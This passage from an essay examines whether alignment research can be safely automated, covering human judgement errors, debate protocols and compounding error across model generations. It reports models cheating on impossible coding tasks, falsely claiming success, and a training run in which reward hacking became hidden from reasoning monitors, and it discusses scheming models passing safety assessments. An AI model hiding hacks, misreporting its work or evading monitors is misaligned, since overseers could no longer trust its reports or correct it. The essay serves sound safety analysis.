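Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has a clear standard of success, as proving a theorem does, and fuzzy if reasonable experts can disagree about the answer. Fuzzy tasks can be easy to supervise; for example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Deciding what an honesty test on a small model implies about a much larger one is both fuzzy and hard to supervise, because people tend to get such questions wrong without finding out.

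The main evidence for this argument comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They abandoned this belief only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

This shows that whole fields can be wrong for decades, but the premise requires judgement to be wrong in a consistent direction, not just occasionally. In the *TASTE* study, experienced researchers at first agreed on which safety experiment was better about as often as chance would predict. That is evidence of noise rather than shared bias. A laboratory could reduce noise, but not shared bias, by asking more people.

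Some evidence suggests that companies are biased when they assess their own models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that a model is unable to scheme. It finds substantive new concerns that affect how much the argument covers, and warns that developers who write their own safety cases are subject to confirmation bias and conflicts of interest. The review supports the premise, but it also shows that outsiders can find some of what a developer misses.

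A more direct test would be to give safety researchers work with planted flaws and count how many they catch. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed this, but its author now thinks the plan mostly does not work in its current form. It is therefore still unknown how often experts miss serious flaws in alignment research.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment research also contains errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to catch: optimisation pressure, unfamiliar mistakes, correlated work, volume, and arguments that people cannot follow.

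Optimisation pressure arises because developers train models on human approval. Suppose 100 reports contain ten errors that reviewers can spot and ten that they cannot. Training on the reviewers' approval might remove nine of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, leaving 11 errors, ten of them hidden. The agent would be more accurate, but reviewers would be able to spot only one error instead of ten, so they would have less reason to be suspicious.

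In this example, training adds no hidden errors, but it can add them if hiding a fault is easier for a model than avoiding it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes such a case in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

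| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, but the solutions suggested that the model was hacking more. If hacks increased in proportion to the suspicious features, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model discussed its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably made it discuss them less.

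This was one small run, and the penalty applied to reasoning rather than research reports. Still, the run shows that training can hide a fault without removing it, even if the model has no plan to deceive. Google could detect the change because the solutions themselves contained signs of hacking. A reviewer deciding whether an honesty test measures honesty may have no such second source of evidence.

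Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. A reviewer can fix this in seconds but may not think to check file names. Models can also recognise a text's author from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways that no reviewer would notice. But if agents and people make different mistakes, each can catch some that the other misses. How much this helps depends on how closely people check the agents' work.

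Correlated work is the best supported of the five reasons, because several studies have measured how often AI models share errors. Models trained with the same reward model (a program that scores answers during training) can also inherit its biases. Human researchers share assumptions too, but they come from different institutions and can build a reputation by proving each other wrong.

A larger volume of research leaves reviewers less time for each report. It also creates more links between studies that somebody would have to trace.

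Finally, a method for aligning a model much more capable than people might depend on concepts that people do not understand, or on patterns that an agent learned from more data than anyone could read. Reviewers would be unable to find errors in an argument that relied on either. This reason is the most speculative and applies only to later generations of models. A company could also refuse to rely on arguments that its staff cannot follow, although it might then have to stop or slow down.

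Many current errors are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which coding tasks were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. The testers knew that the tasks were impossible, so they could recognise every false success. The argument's premise concerns future work for which nobody has known answers to check against.

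Agents that design their own measures could spread an error further. If an agent invents an honesty score that rewards politeness, every later method that agents optimise for this score will inherit the flaw.

### Combining the evidence

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even when every study behind it states its own uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence the next model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. The combined evidence cannot be stronger than that assumption allows, as in the earlier example of ten safety tests.

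Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others do not show up even in a comparison of every pair of papers. Suppose three studies are each wrong 10% of the time, and any two of them are wrong together 1% of the time, as expected if each pair's errors are independent. If all three studies' errors were independent, all three would be wrong together 0.1% of the time. But the third study could be wrong whenever the other two are. All three would then be wrong together 1% of the time, ten times as often, even though no pair shows any correlation.

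The links can also change suddenly. Several papers may assume that a model cannot influence its own training. If a new model learns to do that, the results of all those papers stop holding at once. A forum commenter compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks estimated the correlation between mortgage losses using data from a period when house prices had only risen.

A company could simplify the problem by asking an agent to choose a few key studies, but it would then depend on the agent's judgement of which ones matter. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes draw a network of their evidence and assign a probability to each connection. This shows the dependencies they already know about but doesn't help them find others.

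The premise is hardly disputed, since the same mathematics applies to any body of evidence. How badly people would misjudge the correlations in practice remains an open question.

### Mistakes that deployment would reveal

Most sciences recover from poor judgement because someone eventually tests the mistaken idea and finds that it fails. Bowkis and colleagues think this works well in physics, where tests are relatively easy, and less well in psychology. In alignment, the test that exposes an overly optimistic assessment could be the release of a misaligned model, and the harm might be irreversible.

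How far this premise holds depends on what the model can do. If a chatbot flatters its users, its developer can retrain it. Companies can also release a model in stages, give it few permissions at first and watch what it does. These measures let developers learn from some mistakes, as long as the model cannot do catastrophic damage in the early stages and does not behave differently when it has more power. The premise is therefore more convincing for more capable models, and by the time those exist, people would have handed over most of the research.

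### Alignment research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered many of these problems in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) and was more hopeful. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work is judged by a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Much of science is harder to evaluate, but researchers can still test an interpretation with new predictions and experiments, or check it with mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can evaluate an answer only by thinking and arguing about it.

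Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether a method finds it, or use a model's internal activity to predict what it will do and then run it to check. People have a good record of evaluating this kind of work in physics and biology. Companies also have a strong financial reason to solve the remaining problems, because unreliable evaluation would slow automated research on medicines and on AI itself.

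Carlsmith, who does not claim that experiments can settle everything, proposes automating the work that people can check, then using a very large amount of it to improve how people check the rest. Thousands of agents could test ways of helping human reviewers, study when good behaviour carries over to new tasks, and develop tools for reading a model's internal activity. The first goal would be an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building one should be easier than aligning a system far beyond human ability, and it could help with that harder problem.

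Chen and colleagues' work on ten kinds of misbehaviour supports the first step of this plan. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) answers the argument by pointing out that it tested fixes on benchmarks chosen in advance rather than relying on open-ended human judgement. The agents did no better when they started from ideas written by human researchers, so they may not need much expert guidance, at least on these tasks.

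The harder step is using such results to judge whether a model is safe. Carlsmith agrees that this is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and considers the human record on conceptual questions weak. Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much conceptual work the first goal requires. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it needs no major advance that experiments cannot test. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that even work that seems well defined requires many judgements. An agent that searches for harmful behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret suspicious actions.

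### Human review and weaker trust

In an exchange with Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper, Leike agreed that correlated errors are worth worrying about. But Leike expects a period in which agents do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. Reviewers who notice agents repeating a mistake can change the instructions. Leike also thinks that most of the small judgement calls in a project do not matter much, and that agents would not have to go far beyond human ability to match human researchers, so developers could collect examples and feedback from alignment researchers on the actual work.

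This reply is strong when the important decisions are easy to recognise. Reviewers don't need to check every variable name or chart colour. Pfau's concern is that every part of a project involves judgement, so reviewers cannot isolate the judgement calls and check them. In the honesty study, the line of code that dropped long answers would have looked like routine data cleaning, but it removed most of the lies. Whether Leike is right depends more on whether reviewers can tell which judgement calls matter than on how many do.

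Pfau also expects agents that have read and produced huge amounts of research to develop intuitions about which research is promising, without being able to explain them. People would then have to either follow these intuitions without understanding them or give up much of the speed of automation. Leike considers getting models to do better on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points of the approach, and says researchers have made little progress on it.

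A forum commenter objects that decision makers will not simply trust agents' reports. People who know that some of the work is bad, but not which parts, will give all of it less weight. Millions of agent-written papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human-written ones. The main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence, though the commenter accepts that confirmation bias could still lead some people to believe bad evidence.

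Discounting every paper equally helps, but it is not enough if the papers share an error. Suppose a decision maker counts each agent-written study as one hundredth of an independent study, so that a thousand favourable studies count as ten. With the pass rates from the earlier safety example, the evidence would favour safety by about 59,000 to 1. But if all thousand share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the true ratio is below 10 to 1. The decision maker would have to limit the total weight of all studies that might share a flaw, which again requires knowing which studies those are.

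People who heavily discount the reports also stay close to the opinion they started with. A cautious company would wait for better evidence, while an optimistic competitor could read the same reports and go ahead.

### Learning from easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers need agents that do hard-to-supervise work reliably the first time. They consider two alternatives to training directly on human ratings, which would teach the agents to satisfy the same flawed human judgement.

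One approach is generalization, in which developers train an agent on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't check. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A developer could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those results are already known. An agent that became good at this might have learned what makes models lie, and could use that knowledge to design a better test.

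But the agent might only have learned how models behave on those particular tests. If the tests measure politeness, it might only have learned about politeness. To find out whether the skill carried over to a new experiment, the developer would have to judge that experiment, which nobody could do reliably in the first place. Models' success at writing essays does not show that research skill would carry over, because people can usually tell good writing from bad and so can train models on it directly.

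A good theory of when skills carry over would solve this problem, but none exists yet. Until then, researchers can practise on cases with known answers. They could give an agent the early notes from a finished research project that is too recent to be in its training data, and see whether it reaches the conclusions that proved correct. They could also choose questions that are easy for experts but hard for other people, then test whether a method helps the non-experts. Both tests would show whether a training method works on past research, but future alignment problems may be different.

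### Breaking a judgement into parts

The other approach is scalable oversight, which tries to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one version, called debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The judge does not have to understand the whole subject, because each model has an incentive to point out the weakest step in the other's argument.

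*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version of debate in which one debater breaks a long calculation into steps and states a probability for the result of each. The opponent can stop at any step and challenge it, and the judge then checks only that claim. If the opponent never objects, the first debater wins. This lets people oversee calculations far too long for them to carry out.

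The guarantee applies to calculations whose outcome does not depend too strongly on the individual human judgements. Roughly, if every judgement is off by at most *ε*, the probability of the final answer must change by no more than *K* × *ε*. With *K* = 10, a bias of three percentage points in each judgement could move the final probability by up to 30 points. A systematic human bias can therefore distort the result of a debate even when both sides follow the rules perfectly.

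Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Each step is 99% likely to be correct, so the opponent has no good step to challenge, even though the argument certainly fails. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes earlier progress on this problem and presents a new protocol. The paper proves that no other protocol can do better on any given problem without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements.

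Experiments give some support to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs, so that judges got no credit for answers they already knew. Debate helped people correct their mistakes, but the results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. The results for people matter more for this argument, because people would be supervising more capable systems.

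*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate can help a weaker judge recognise correct answers, but it tested only tasks with verifiable answers, such as programming problems. Earlier experiments found the clearest benefit when debaters could quote from a text the judge had not read, and smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. These results don't show how well debate would work on a question such as whether an honesty test is relevant to a future model.

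Bowkis and colleagues see two open problems with this approach. Some of the smaller questions still require judgement, such as how much we can learn about Agent N+1 from an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model. And breaking up the task helps only if these questions are easier than the original one. Carlsmith has a similar worry, and doubts that a huge team of untrained workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely the task was divided. But Carlsmith also notes that the first agents would only have to match top experts, so the gap between them and their reviewers would be much smaller.

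The other open problem is combining the answers to the smaller questions. Most debate methods treat a claim as a logical argument that holds if every step holds. In a safety assessment, however, the answers are probabilities with correlated errors, and existing methods have no good way to combine them. One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would show how good the condensed version is. People would have less to read and fewer correlations to consider. But if the original studies share an error, an accurate condensed version will contain it too.

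### A chain of generations

In this plan each model helps to assess the next one, so the risks add up. Suppose each assessment has a 5% chance of containing a critical undetected error. If that chance stays the same as long as all earlier assessments were sound, the probability of at least one such error in five generations is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The same formula applies to a chain of research steps that are each right or wrong. The probability is 40% after ten generations. Keeping it below 5% over five generations would require an error rate of about 1% per assessment.

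The 5% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. It is the rate of wrong assessments, and a model may be safe even when the evidence for its safety is worthless. If half of the wrongly assessed models were safe, the chance of accepting at least one dangerous model in five generations would be about 12%.

Treating the generations as independent is convenient but unrealistic, because they may use the same methods and learn from the same papers. If one shared assumption causes all the errors, the five assessments are either all right or all wrong, and the chance of any error falls from 23% to 5%. But if they are wrong, none of the four later assessments can catch the error.

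The error rate may also change from one generation to the next.

| What happens over five generations | Result |
|---|---|
| The error rate stays at 5% | 23% chance of at least one error |
| Better tools halve the rate each generation | 9% chance of at least one error |
| Harder work doubles the rate every two generations | 45% chance of at least one error |
| The rate stays at 5%, but each generation repairs half of the errors it inherits | 9% chance that an error remains at the end |

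Carlsmith's plan is meant to lower error rates over time by having each generation of models improve the methods for checking the next. Bowkis and colleagues fear that error rates will rise instead, because later models will produce work that people find harder to judge and will have more ways to be misaligned.

Fixing an error later helps only if it has not already caused irreversible harm. A later agent might find the mistaken assumption in an old paper, much as Luo found the fault in the chemistry script by repeating old calculations. But the undetected error could have let a scheming model pass its assessment. That model would then take part in the next assessment, and the assumption that agents do not sabotage the research would no longer hold. Anyone assessing Agent N+1 therefore also has to estimate whether people will be able to judge the research that agent produces.
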